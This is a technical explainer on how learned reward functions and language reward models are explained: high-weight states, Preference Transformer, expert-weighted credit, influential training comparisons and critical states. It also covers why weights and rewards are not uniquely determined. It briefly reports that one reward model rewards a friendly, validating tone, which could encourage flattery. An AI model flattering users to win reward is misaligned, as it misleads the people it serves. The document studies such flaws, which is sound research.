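# From high-weight states to rules and features: explaining what a learned reward function rewards

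## What is a learned reward function, and in what ways can it be explained?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an AI system does. Reinforcement learning trains the system by trial and error to get higher numbers. For some tasks a programmer can write the function by hand, such as one point when the player scores and zero otherwise. Nobody has a formula for a properly cleaned table or a helpful answer, so for such tasks developers train a second system, called a learned reward function or reward model, to produce the numbers. It usually learns from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Most reward models are neural networks, and reading their parameters does not reveal what they reward.

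One way to explain a learned reward function is to show the cases that counted most in it. *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning* (Zhang and Kashima, 2023) does this for BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player steers a spacecraft and shoots at enemies. Its method learns a reward function together with a weight for each game screen, and the screens with the largest weights serve as examples. Zhang and Kashima remark that these screens "can be used to construct other types of explanations if necessary", but they don't construct any. Whether anyone can, for game screens or for the answers that shape a language model, depends on what the other types are and what counts as constructing one.

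### How a network learns rewards from comparisons

The vocabulary comes from control tasks. A state is an agent's situation at one time step, such as one game screen. The agent takes an action, and the next state follows. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short part of a trajectory. The reward function gives each state a number (some versions score the action too), and the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment. The agent learns to maximize its return, often with later rewards counting for less.

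*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied learning from comparisons to Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, that they were tied, or that they could not be compared. They did not score the clips. The reward function was then trained to assign rewards to individual moments that would explain people's choices between clips. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the current reward function and produced new clips for comparison.

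What connects moments to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring segment A to segment B rises with A's return minus B's, through a logistic function. With G for the return:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work the same way: the gap in Elo points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

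In an invented game, a boat picks up floating crates, and the game ends if it hits a rock. In segment A the boat closes in on a crate, and a learned reward function gives the three screens 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. In segment B it drifts towards a rock, and the three screens get 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. The returns are 1.1 and 0.1, so the formula gives 3.00 / (3.00 + 1.11), a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The training penalty is about 0.31 (−ln 0.73) if the person chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B, in which case training changes the rewards more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

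The setup is simpler for language models. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional reward model as taking a prompt and an answer and returning one number for the whole answer. Training applies the same logistic formula to the difference between the preferred answer's number and the rejected one's. Because there are no separate time steps to pick out, the counterpart of an important state is an important answer or pair of answers.

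Only differences between returns enter the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every screen in the boat game raises the returns to 16.1 and 15.1 but leaves the chance at 73%. Subtracting 5 also leaves it at 73%. But an agent trained on the first version gains by staying afloat as long as it can, while an agent trained on the second loses about 5 on every screen, so its best plan is to hit a rock at once. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that where tasks can end early, two reward functions that differ by a constant can call for different behaviour yet predict exactly the same preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited.

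An explanation of a learned reward function describes the particular function that training produced, and some of that function's numbers are set by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero because the comparisons they trained on don't determine the rewards' absolute level, so a negative reward in their system means only "below average". Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, used the same freedom to replace learned rewards with simpler equivalent ones before plotting them. The simpler versions were often much easier to understand, but the number shown for a given state may no longer be the one the agent trained on.

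### Why explain the reward and not just watch the agent

Developers commonly judge a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching the agent's behaviour, which is easier to examine than the function itself. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, gave several reasons why this is not enough. If the agent fails, the fault may lie in the reward or in the agent's training, and the failure alone does not show which. An agent can also behave well under a wrong reward until its surroundings change. The paper's example is a car that learns a reward function from a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the learned function ends up rewarding braking when the light is on. On ordinary roads, this mistake could stay hidden for a long time.

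They also argued that a reward function may simply be the easier thing to understand. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, a passenger whose friend drives to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict the turns but can predict the arrival. Goals can be simple even when the means of reaching them are complicated, and the gap should widen as agents become more capable. This is plausible for goals but less clearly true of the networks that compute them. A reward model for language is itself a large language model with a different output, and a simple goal, if there is one, may be encoded in billions of parameters.

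Research on explaining agents has mostly focused on things other than the learned reward function. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them into three groups by what they try to explain: the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), a particular sequence of events, or a single action.

### One game state, explained in three ways

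van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating XAI*, contrast two styles of explanation with the case of a system that advises diabetes patients on insulin. Today it is 8 degrees and the system advises a lower dose. An explanation by rule gives the thresholds: below 10 degrees a lower dose, above 30 degrees a normal one. An explanation by example points to yesterday, when it was 7 degrees and the same advice proved correct, and to a day two months ago when it was 31 degrees and a normal dose was right. A third style, common in machine learning, lists properties of the input and how much each one moved the output.

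All three also apply to rewards. Suppose the boat has a crate one square ahead, a rock two squares to the left and half a tank of fuel, and the learned reward function gives this screen a reward of 0.7.

- **By example.** Show the screen beside two others. One is the same without the rock and gets 0.9; the other is the same without the crate and gets −0.2.
- **By features.** The crate adds 0.9, the rock takes away 0.2, and the fuel makes no difference.
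- **By rule.** If a crate is within one square and no rock touches the boat, the reward is between 0.6 and 1.0.

The three explanations agree about this screen but leave the reader different things to work out. The examples are exact, since each is a real input with its real reward, but the reader has to guess what the screens have in common and where the reward would change. The guess is easy in this invented case because the screens differ in one object, but real game screens differ in dozens of ways at once. Van der Waa and colleagues expected examples to give people a limited understanding of their system because users have to infer the boundary that a rule gives explicitly.

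The feature list shows which features matter, but not when their weights apply. Perhaps a crate adds 0.9 only while the boat has room for it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this problem with a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" pushes the label towards positive, but a reader who applies that weight to another sentence will often be wrong. The paper proposes using rules instead, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' both occur, the label is almost always positive". Such a rule makes clear when it applies, but it explains nothing outside those conditions, and a person may need a great many rules to understand the whole program.

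### One reward or the whole function

Each explanation of the boat screen is local, meaning that it accounts for one output, whereas a global explanation covers the whole function. Any of the three types can be local or global. A rule, for example, can explain one output, like the one about "not bad", or belong to a set that covers the whole function. Bewley and Lecue's *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) presents such a set as a reward tree, learned from preferences, in which every path of conditions ends in a reward value. The tree is the reward function, so the rules don't have to approximate it. Zhang and Kashima objected that the approach does not scale to complex tasks with high-dimensional inputs, and a game screen with thousands of pixels is such an input.

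When the reward function is an ordinary network, people can try to build a general explanation from local ones. He and colleagues trained a language model to compare two answers and briefly describe behaviours that could explain why one scored higher. They collected descriptions from many pairs, removed duplicates and grouped the rest. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, this revealed patterns that no single score could have shown, including answering plainly and immediately, breaking a process into ordered steps, and using a friendly, validating tone. The first two seem like signs of quality, but rewarding the third could encourage flattery. Grouping the descriptions also discards the circumstances in which each one held, and a friendly tone that raised one answer's score may not raise another's. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the same problem with simple imitations of complex models,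 where users draw wrong conclusions because they cannot tell where the imitation is faithful.

A collection of high-weight states falls between a local and a global explanation. It is meant to convey something about the whole reward function, and choosing states by weight is better than choosing them at random. In Zhang and Kashima's example of a maze, a random sample would consist largely of dead ends. But the collection doesn't show how to generalize from the selected states to all the others. Converting the states into features or rules is meant to provide that generalization.

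### What a successful conversion would need

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation's predictions match the reward function's outputs. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* calls an explanation without fidelity useless and distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which is correctness on new data. The distinction matters when, for example, the learned function wrongly rewards braking when a light is on. A faithful explanation must reproduce that mistake, because a more sensible-sounding one would hide it from anyone inspecting the function.

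Coverage is the share of relevant cases to which an explanation applies. Suppose the conditions of the boat rule hold on 120 out of 1,000 screens, and on 108 of those the reward lies between 0.6 and 1.0, as the rule predicts. The rule's coverage is 12%, and it is right in 90% of the cases it covers. Either figure is easy to inflate alone. "Every reward is between −5 and 5" may be true of all 1,000 screens, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from it. Coverage also depends on where the screens come from. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the probability that a rule applies to a case drawn from a stated distribution, and a skilled player's boat will be beside a crate far more often than a beginner's. A rule that fits every high-weight screen could still apply to hardly any ordinary moments of play.

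This is why the cases used to build an explanation cannot also be the test of it. The new explanation has to predict rewards on states or answers that played no part in its making. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, ran a test of this sort in a small simulated burning building. Each explanation was a pair of short trajectories from the same starting state, with the average reward of each. They trained a separate network on 800 such pairs, described by 46 hand-made features, and asked it for the rewards of trajectories it had not met. Its predictions correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at most. Examples had therefore passed on a good part of the function, to a network at least, and had left a good part out. (A correlation also overlooks a constant error, which the boat game shows is harmless only if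 an agent cannot end the task early.)

Later work on language reward models has tried this conversion. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models made of 20 scoring parts, with a router that sets how much each part counts for a given prompt. For each part, they took the ten pairs of answers on which it contributed most to the difference in reward, and had a language model describe what the pairs had in common. On held-out pairs, the fit between description and contribution had a rank correlation of 0.36 on one dataset and 0.42 on another, compared with 0.26 and 0.34 for an earlier method that chose examples by the router's weight alone. The choice of examples evidently matters, but even the better descriptions leave much of each part's behaviour unexplained.

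A high score on unseen material can also overstate how good an explanation is. He and colleagues tested their explainer on 300 new pairs of answers, and in the best case its descriptions predicted the reward model's choice about 92% of the time. But the explainer wrote each description after seeing the pair with the higher-scored answer marked, and the description was then tested on that same pair. The same explainer did much worse on a counterfactual test, which changes one property of an input and measures the change in reward. Only 48% of its descriptions named a behaviour that raised the reward when a rewriter added it to the worse answer and lowered the reward when the rewriter removed it from the better one.

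Zhang and Kashima's BeamRider screens cannot yet be tested this way. Zhang and Kashima sorted them by eye into groups, such as screens on which the agent's ship is destroyed. To turn a group into a rule, someone would have to state its condition precisely enough for a program to check, specify the reward to expect when the condition holds, and then test the rule on screens outside the selection.

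## How are the examples chosen?

Any rule or feature list built from examples depends on which examples are used. In the boat game, the screen where the boat touches a crate may have the highest reward, although steering no longer matters by then. The turn that made the catch possible came several screens earlier and may have earned nothing. A person comparing two clips might overlook both and judge by a near miss with a rock. Methods differ in which of these moments they select, and some methods for language models select training comparisons instead. An "important" example may therefore explain the reward, the predicted preference, the influence of the training data or the agent's policy.

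### A weight for every state

Zhang and Kashima assume that only a few states in a long sequence matter to a preference. Their model has three parts, trained together. An encoder turns each state into a vector e(s), a list of numbers that describes the state. For game screens, the encoder is a convolutional network, a standard design for images. A weighting network turns e(s) into a single number w(s), the state weight. The third part is a reward vector θ, which has the same length as e(s).

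To compute the return of a trajectory τ, the model multiplies each state's vector by its weight, adds up the results and takes the inner product with θ:

$$G(\tau) = \theta^\top \sum_{s \in \tau} w(s)\, e(s)$$

The sum splits into one term per state, and that term is the state's reward:

$$R(s) = \theta^\top w(s)\, e(s)$$

The return is still a sum of rewards, so the Bradley-Terry formula applies as before. But each reward is now a product of the weight and an unweighted score, θᵀe(s). The six boat screens behind the 73% prediction might split up like this:

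| Screen | Unweighted score | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: open water | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2: crate in view | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A3: crate one square away | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B1: open water | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B2: drifting | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| B3: rock close by | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The examples with the highest weight are A3, where the crate is close by, and B3, where the rock is close by. Ranking by the size of the reward would put B3 below A2 and level with the uneventful B2.

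Nothing so far forces most of the weights to be small. The model could give every state a weight of 1 and leave the rest to the encoder and θ. Zhang and Kashima therefore add two penalties to the usual loss for mispredicted preferences. With M pairs of segments in the training data, the full loss is:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_{s} |w(s)|, \qquad L_2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_{t} \big(w(s_t) - w(s_{t+1})\big)^2$$

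L₁ penalizes every nonzero weight, so a state keeps a large weight only if it helps to predict preferences. For the boat pair, the absolute weights sum to 1.95 and the squared differences to 0.115. With both multipliers at 0.1, the penalties add about 0.21 to a prediction loss of 0.31, which strongly favors shrinking any weight that barely improves the prediction.

L₂ penalizes abrupt changes in weight. A jump from 0 to 1 in one step adds a penalty of 1, but the same rise spread evenly over four steps adds only 0.25. Zhang and Kashima wanted this because important events, such as an enemy spacecraft approaching, last for several screens. As a side effect, high-weight states come in runs, and the ten highest-weight screens of a game could easily be near-copies of one moment. When Zhang and Kashima inspected 60 BeamRider states, they took only the highest-weight state from each segment.

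In preliminary experiments, training from scratch with the penalties left almost every weight near zero, probably because a new network's outputs start close to zero and the penalties hold them there. Zhang and Kashima therefore start with small multipliers and raise them linearly, so that the model first learns to predict preferences and the growing penalties then push the weights of unneeded states toward zero. They choose the final multipliers from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 using a held-out tenth of the comparisons. The penalties don't fix the scale of the weights. Halving every weight and doubling θ would leave all the rewards unchanged, so weights can be compared only within the same trained model.

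### What the weights cost in performance

In experiments published in 2023, Zhang and Kashima used 17 datasets of recorded behaviour. Nine came from Atari games and eight from four simulated robots, with one dataset from a middling agent and one from an expert for each robot. From each dataset, they sampled 250 trajectories, cut three 60-state segments from each trajectory, and formed 5,000 pairs. They also masked the scores on the Atari screens, because a model could otherwise rely on the score and learn little else.

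A program, not a person, labelled each pair of segments three times, sampling its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula with the task's true rewards. The formula gives every reward in a segment equal weight, so a state can affect the labels only through its true reward, not by being memorable. On every dataset, at least the middle half of the learned weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, as the first penalty is designed to encourage.

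The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and compared them with agents trained on rewards from the standard method of Christiano and colleagues. The weighted version did better on nine of the 17 datasets. The largest gain was on Hero, where it averaged 4,398 points against 1,044. On Enduro it averaged 915 against 628. Pong is also among the nine, but the scores were −19.86 and −19.89, so both agents lost almost every point. On BeamRider the weighted version scored slightly lower, 4,438 against 4,681, with standard errors of 800 or more.

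Zhang and Kashima name four datasets on which their method fell behind, including Seaquest and the medium-quality versions of Hopper and Ant. They suggest that assuming that only a few states are important works poorly for tasks where the true reward arrives at nearly every step. With only five runs per dataset, many of the differences in either direction could be due to chance. Still, it seems a developer can use the weights to get examples without accepting a much worse reward function.

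The weight is a factor in R(s), so a high-weight state is, at least by construction, an example of the reward function itself. It also helps explain the predicted preference, because the same R(s) enters the return. The rock screen suggests that a high weight need not mean a high reward. Later designs separate the reward from the preference.

### Weights that depend on the whole clip

The standard model assumes that each reward depends only on the current state and action, and that people add the rewards up evenly. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) drops both assumptions. People watch a clip in order, so earlier events can affect how they judge later ones, and psychologists have found that remarkable moments weigh heavily when people evaluate an experience. Some goals also depend on more than the current state. When a one-legged robot is supposed to do a double backflip, the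 value of a landing depends on how many times the robot has turned. With 300 human comparisons, an agent learned the double backflip from history-dependent rewards, while an agent with single-state rewards failed.

The model uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It reads a segment step by step and produces, for each step, a summary of everything up to that point. A final layer turns each summary into a reward r̂ and two further vectors, a query q and a key k. The match between the query of step i and the key of step t sets how strongly step i draws on the reward at step t. Averaging over all H steps in the segment gives each step its weight:

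$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

These weights are positive and add up to 1 within a segment, so one step can gain weight only if others lose it. They also depend on what happens later in the segment. The same robot pose can therefore have a large weight in one segment and a small one in another. In Zhang and Kashima's model, by contrast, a state has the same weight wherever it appears.

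Kim and colleagues plotted the rewards and weights for two segments in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. In the successful segment, the weight spikes as the robot turns right towards the goal. In the other, it spikes when the robot flips over. The reward instead rises gradually as the robot nears the goal and drops when the robot is on its back. The spikes fall where a human viewer would expect them to, but two plots can't show how often the weight spikes at unimportant moments.

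An agent trained on this model receives the unweighted r̂ at each step. A spike in the weights therefore helps to explain why the model predicts that a person would prefer one clip to another, but it does not show how much reward the agent receives at that step. Because r̂ also depends on earlier steps, a faithful example would have to include those steps, not just a single frame.

Kim and colleagues labelled the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per task. On the maze tasks their agents averaged a score of 49, against 20 for the standard model and 59 for agents trained on the true reward. On robot-arm tasks the gain was small, 75% success against 73%. They also compared their own labels with those of a program that added up true rewards, and the two often disagreed. For instance, the program could not account for which way the robot was heading. Zhang and Kashima's examples came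 entirely from simulated judgements, so other screens might have come out as important if people had compared the same games.

### Weights borrowed from an expert

A person who compares two segments gives one label for dozens of steps, and many ways of dividing the credit fit that label equally well. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows the result for a robot arm that has to close a box. The standard model's rewards were almost flat across the segment, although the true reward varied a good deal. Preference Transformer's rewards varied more but still differed substantially from the true reward. Gao and colleagues consider its attention weights hard to interpret because they, too, are learned only from labels on whole segments.

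They attribute this to the loss, which they say stops changing the reward function once the preferred segment has the higher total. In fact, its effect only weakens (in the boat example the loss is still 0.31 at a gap of 1). But the standard loss does depend only on the segments' totals, so a flat reward with the right totals gets the same loss as one with a peak in the right place.

Their remedy is to take the weights from a demonstration by an expert. For each step in a segment, a search finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and records the distance d. Smaller distances get larger weights:

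$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}}$$

The temperature T controls how much more weight the closest matches get. If three steps lie at distances 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 from the demonstration and T is 0.7, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A very high temperature makes the weights equal, as in the standard model. The weighted sum of rewards then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts only the reward network.

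With one demonstration and 100 comparisons, agents trained this way closed the box in 47% of attempts, compared with 2% for the standard model and 1% for Preference Transformer. The comparison was uneven because the other two methods had no demonstration to learn from, but methods that used the demonstration in other ways also did worse on most of the eight tasks. In a separate test with 200 human labels, the method reached 56% on the box task and Preference Transformer reached 19%. The learned rewards were also closer to the true ones. In a task of unplugging a peg, the true reward is low for most steps and high for a few. The new model's rewards followed the same pattern, while the standard model gave most steps a middling reward.

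The search fixes the weights before any reward function exists, so a step's high weight is not evidence of what that function rewards. The weights would be the same if every person had chosen the opposite segment. A high weight means that a step resembles what the expert did. Training uses the weights to guide which steps get credit for a preference, but the reward network's output at each step is a separate number. Closeness to an expert is also a poor reward by itself. On a drawer-opening task, agents rewarded directly for it succeeded in under 2% of attempts, compared with 99% for the full method.

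Weighting steps by their similarity to an expert's also favors successes. A step where the robot drops the lid probably resembles nothing in the demonstration and gets a small weight, even if it was the reason the person rejected the clip. Preference Transformer, by contrast, gave one of its largest weights to a comparable failure, in which the robot flipped over. The steps closest to an expert's would probably show little about what a reward function punishes.

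### Training comparisons as examples

For language models, an example can be a past judgement. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start from an unsatisfactory answer from a trained model. They assume the answer had a high reward, since the model was trained to produce high-reward answers, and ask which training comparisons are responsible.

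A language reward model usually ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt x and answer y into a feature vector φ(x, y), and the reward is the inner product of φ(x, y) with a parameter vector. For each training comparison i, Δᵢ is the preferred answer's feature vector minus the rejected answer's. The inner product of Δᵢ with the parameter vector is the margin between the two answers' rewards, which the model is trained to make large. If the unsatisfactory answer's feature vector is a weighted average of several Δᵢ, its reward is the same weighted average of their margins. For example, if two comparisons have equal weights and margins of 0.8 and 0.4, the answer's reward is 0.6.

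Many sets of comparisons may work, so Liu and colleagues look for the set S from the training data D that lies closest to the answer:

$$\min_{S \subseteq D} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \hat\phi \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\phi = \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i \Delta_i,\;\; \omega_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i = 1$$

Here φ̂ is the answer's feature vector or, if no weighted average of the comparisons can equal that vector, the nearest point that a weighted average can equal. Checking every possible set of comparisons would take far too long, so the algorithm adds comparisons one at a time, nearest first, until some weighted average of the chosen ones equals φ̂. This is much faster but does not guarantee the best set.

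In one case a user had a job interview at a relaxed coffee shop and wanted to look professional. The model suggested leggings, a loose T-shirt or a cropped sweater. In one of the comparisons the algorithm found, a user had asked for comfortable, casual trousers and the preferred answer recommended leggings, which was reasonable advice for that question. The example suggests that the reward model learned to reward casual clothes and does so even in a setting where they don't belong, which would be hard to guess from the reward alone.

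For one small model, the algorithm traced 147 unsatisfactory answers to 1,073 comparisons (2.4% of the reward model's training data). To test whether these were the right comparisons, Liu and colleagues partly reversed the reward model's training on them. They then used the altered reward to train the language model further on the prompts it had answered badly, while keeping its behaviour on other prompts close to the original. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the new answers to the badly answered prompts beat the old ones 69% to 81% of the time. Answers to unseen prompts also improved.

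That is decent evidence that the procedure is useful, but weaker evidence that the selected comparisons caused the bad answers, because the extra training targeted those prompts directly and could have helped by itself. Reversing the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would separate the two effects. The decomposition also can't explain the reward a single answer gets from margins alone, since comparisons don't fix the rewards' absolute level.

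The number of examples also matters, since nobody will read a thousand comparisons. But showing only the few with the largest estimated influence can be worse than showing a random few. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested both on ordinary language models with up to about a billion parameters. It measured how well a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients (the directions in which each example pushes the model's parameters) could reproduce the gradient of the output to be explained. On its scale, higher is better, and 0 decibels is no better than using no examples. Ten random examples scored −2.6, while the ten most influential, by either of two common estimates, scored below −22.

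Part of the trouble is that such lists contain outliers that influence everything and examples that nearly duplicate one another. The measure probably contributes too. The shares have to add up to 1, so a set of examples with very large gradients can't reproduce a small gradient. The ten least influential examples scored about −0.1, which beats random choice but is also roughly what ten examples with almost no gradient would get. Schoenegger and Roth improved the influential sets by about three decibels when they chose examples that also covered the range of the top hundred. Choosing examples by simple word overlap with the output did far better, scoring 22, or 30 when the examples were also chosen for coverage.

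Their warning about duplicates also applies to reward models, though they studied other kinds of model. It applies especially to Zhang and Kashima's states, because the second penalty gives neighbouring states similar weights. Liu and colleagues' condition offers some protection, since near-identical comparisons that all lie on one side of φ̂ can't average to φ̂.

### Critical states from an agent's policy

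An older line of work selects states without looking inside the reward function at all. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if it matters a great deal which action the agent takes. They use Q(s, a), the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and compare the best action with the average over all actions in the set A:

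$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Suppose the boat is about to hit a rock. Steering away is worth 4 and each of three other actions is worth −6, so the gap is 7.5. In open water the four actions are worth 3.0, 2.9, 2.9 and 2.8, and the gap is 0.1. Any threshold t between 0.1 and 7.5 selects only the first screen. A screen on which the boat has just collected a crate could have the highest reward in the game and still fall below the threshold.

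Huang and colleagues also dealt with duplicates. They took the most critical tenth of the states from 10,000 steps of simulated driving, grouped them into ten clusters by similarity, and showed people the most critical state from each. In a study with 60 participants, those who saw these ten states for a better and a worse driving policy chose to take control from the worse one more often. Participants who watched a minute of driving, or saw random states, did not reliably make that distinction. An earlier study with the game Pong found a weakness. People lost trust when they saw a wrong action, but their trust did not fall significantly when a state that should have been on the list was missing.

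Such examples explain the policy. The learned reward affects them only through the agent trained on it, and they also depend on the surroundings. If the rocks were closer together, the boat would pass through many more critical states, but the reward for each screen could stay the same.

Even for policies, researchers disagree about what makes a state critical. Huang and colleagues offer a second definition, under which a state is critical if the agent's choice of action is nearly certain. *CARL* (2025), a method for training agents on tasks with many steps, instead looks for states where the choice is most uncertain. Both definitions can be sensible. Huang and colleagues trained their policies to act as randomly as they could without losing reward, so certainty showed that the choice mattered. In *CARL*, uncertainty marks a decision with several plausible options, where more practice should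 help most.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define criticality by the harm a small error can do. They train an adversary that nudges a robot's movements within a fixed limit, and score each state by how much the worst nudge raises the chance of failure. In a recording of a robot picking up a hammer, the score peaks as the gripper lines up with the handle, before it touches anything. The measure from Huang and colleagues peaks later, during contact, because it averages over all actions, including ones the robot would never take.

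Ciftci and colleagues then gave critical states more weight when training robots to imitate demonstrations. Weighting by their own scores raised average success on four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%, while weighting by Huang and colleagues' scores lowered it to 46%. On a real robot arm, Ciftci and colleagues' scores raised success from 56% to 76% on one task and from 56% to 88% on another, with 25 attempts each. The adversary learned only from whether the robot completed the task, so there was no learned reward function for these states to explain.

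## Does a high weight mean that a state is rewarded?

A high weight does not guarantee a high reward, even in Zhang and Kashima's model, where the weight is a factor in the reward. Suppose the encodings have only two entries and the reward vector θ is (1, 0), so only the first entry counts towards the reward. State P has the encoding (0.1, 2) and a weight of 0.9. State Q has the encoding (3, 0) and a weight of 0.2.

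$$R(P) = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09, \qquad R(Q) = 0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$$

P has more than four times Q's weight but less than a sixth of Q's reward. Zhang and Kashima write that a state with a larger absolute weight matters more both to the vector that summarizes a trajectory and to the return. For P, this is true of the vector, to which it adds (0.09, 1.8), but not of the return, because the 1.8 adds nothing to the inner product with θ. If P's encoding were (0, 2), its weight would still be 0.9, but its reward would be zero.

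The boat game shows the same gap on a smaller scale. The crate screen A3 and the rock screen B3 both have a weight of 0.5, but leaving out a state changes the return by that state's reward, whatever its weight. Without A3, segment A's return falls from 1.1 to 0.4, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A falls from 73% to 57%. Without B3, segment B's return rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and that chance falls only from 73% to 69%.

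### The same rewards with the weights reversed

The weights have a deeper problem, which Zhang and Kashima do not discuss but which follows from their formula. Pick a positive number c(s) for each state, divide the state's weight by it and multiply the encoding by it:

$$w'(s) = \frac{w(s)}{c(s)}, \qquad e'(s) = c(s)\,e(s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta^\top w'(s)\,e'(s) = \theta^\top w(s)\,e(s)$$

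Every reward, return and predicted preference stays the same. Applying this to Q alone, with c = 0.1, changes its encoding to (0.3, 0) and its weight to 2, but its reward is still 0.6. Q now has a higher weight than P, 2 compared with 0.9. No number of comparisons could show which version is right, because both predict the same answer to every comparison.

Halving all the weights and doubling θ preserves the order of the weights. Here c can differ from state to state, so the order can change too. The one restriction is that two states with the same encoding must have the same weight, because the weighting network computes the weight from the encoding. P and Q have different encodings in both versions, so a flexible enough network can produce either pair of weights.

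The penalties do differ between the versions, because they depend on the weights. The absolute weights of P and Q sum to 1.1 in the original version and 2.9 in the altered one, so the L₁ penalty is lower for the original. But neither penalty limits the size of the encodings. If all the encodings in the boat example grow tenfold and all the weights shrink to a tenth, the penalties fall from about 0.21 to 0.02 without changing any reward. The loss as printed therefore has no best set of nonzero weights, because shrinking them and enlarging the encodings to match always lowers it.

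In practice, training starts from small random values and stops after a limited number of steps, which presumably keeps the encodings from growing much. Still, this freedom may have contributed to the near-zero weights that Zhang and Kashima saw when they trained from scratch.

Giving every encoding the same length would remove the freedom. The paper's equations don't include this step, though an implementation could add it. With encodings of length 1, a state with reward R(s) needs an absolute weight of at least |R(s)|/‖θ‖, and the L₁ penalty would push each weight towards that minimum. Apart from the effect of the smoothing penalty, ranking states by weight would then approach ranking them by absolute reward, so the weights would add little information.

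The selected states may still be informative, since training produces one particular set of weights. A simple check would be to train the model several times from different random starting points and see whether the same states get the highest weights. Zhang and Kashima repeated their experiments five times but reported average scores, not how much the selected states overlapped.

### Weights that never reach the agent

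Preference Transformer separates weight from reward more explicitly, since the agent receives only the unweighted rewards. Suppose a segment has two steps, with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 1 and 4. Each step contributes 0.8 to the weighted sum, so they count equally towards the predicted preference. But the agent receives four times as much reward for the step with the lower weight.

Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with rewards of 1.6 and 1.6 would give the same sum, and so the same prediction, for this segment. But an agent trained on those rewards would have no reason to favor either step. Trading weight against reward can therefore change what the agent learns to do. This doesn't happen in Zhang and Kashima's model, where the agent receives the product of weight and encoding, so trading one against the other leaves its rewards unchanged. Kim and colleagues left using the weights in the agent's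 training to future work.

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) estimates each state's importance from a model of how the environment changes, and adds a training objective that pushes rewards to be proportional to that importance. If the objective succeeds, important states have high rewards, even though the importance estimate isn't based on anyone's opinion of the state.

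### The rewards are not unique either

Ignoring the weights and showing the states with the largest rewards is not clearly safer, because the rewards are partly arbitrary too. Adding 5 to the reward of every boat screen left the prediction unchanged only because both segments had three screens. If B had only two, its return would rise by 10 and A's by 15, and the prediction would change. The standard method does not determine this constant because it compares segments of equal length.

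Adding a constant to every reward preserves their order but can change the order of their absolute values. Subtracting 0.7 from the reward of every boat screen moves the crate screen A3 from 0.7 to 0 and the rock screen B3 from −0.2 to −0.9. A list of the states with the largest absolute rewards therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero. The L₁ penalty indirectly influences where zero falls. A state with zero weight has zero reward, so the penalty favors a constant that puts as many states as possible near zero.

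Other changes affect even the order of the rewards while leaving the best behaviour alone. The best-known is potential shaping. A potential Φ gives each state a number, with 0 for states in which the task has ended. With s′ for the next state and γ for the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, the shaped reward is:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

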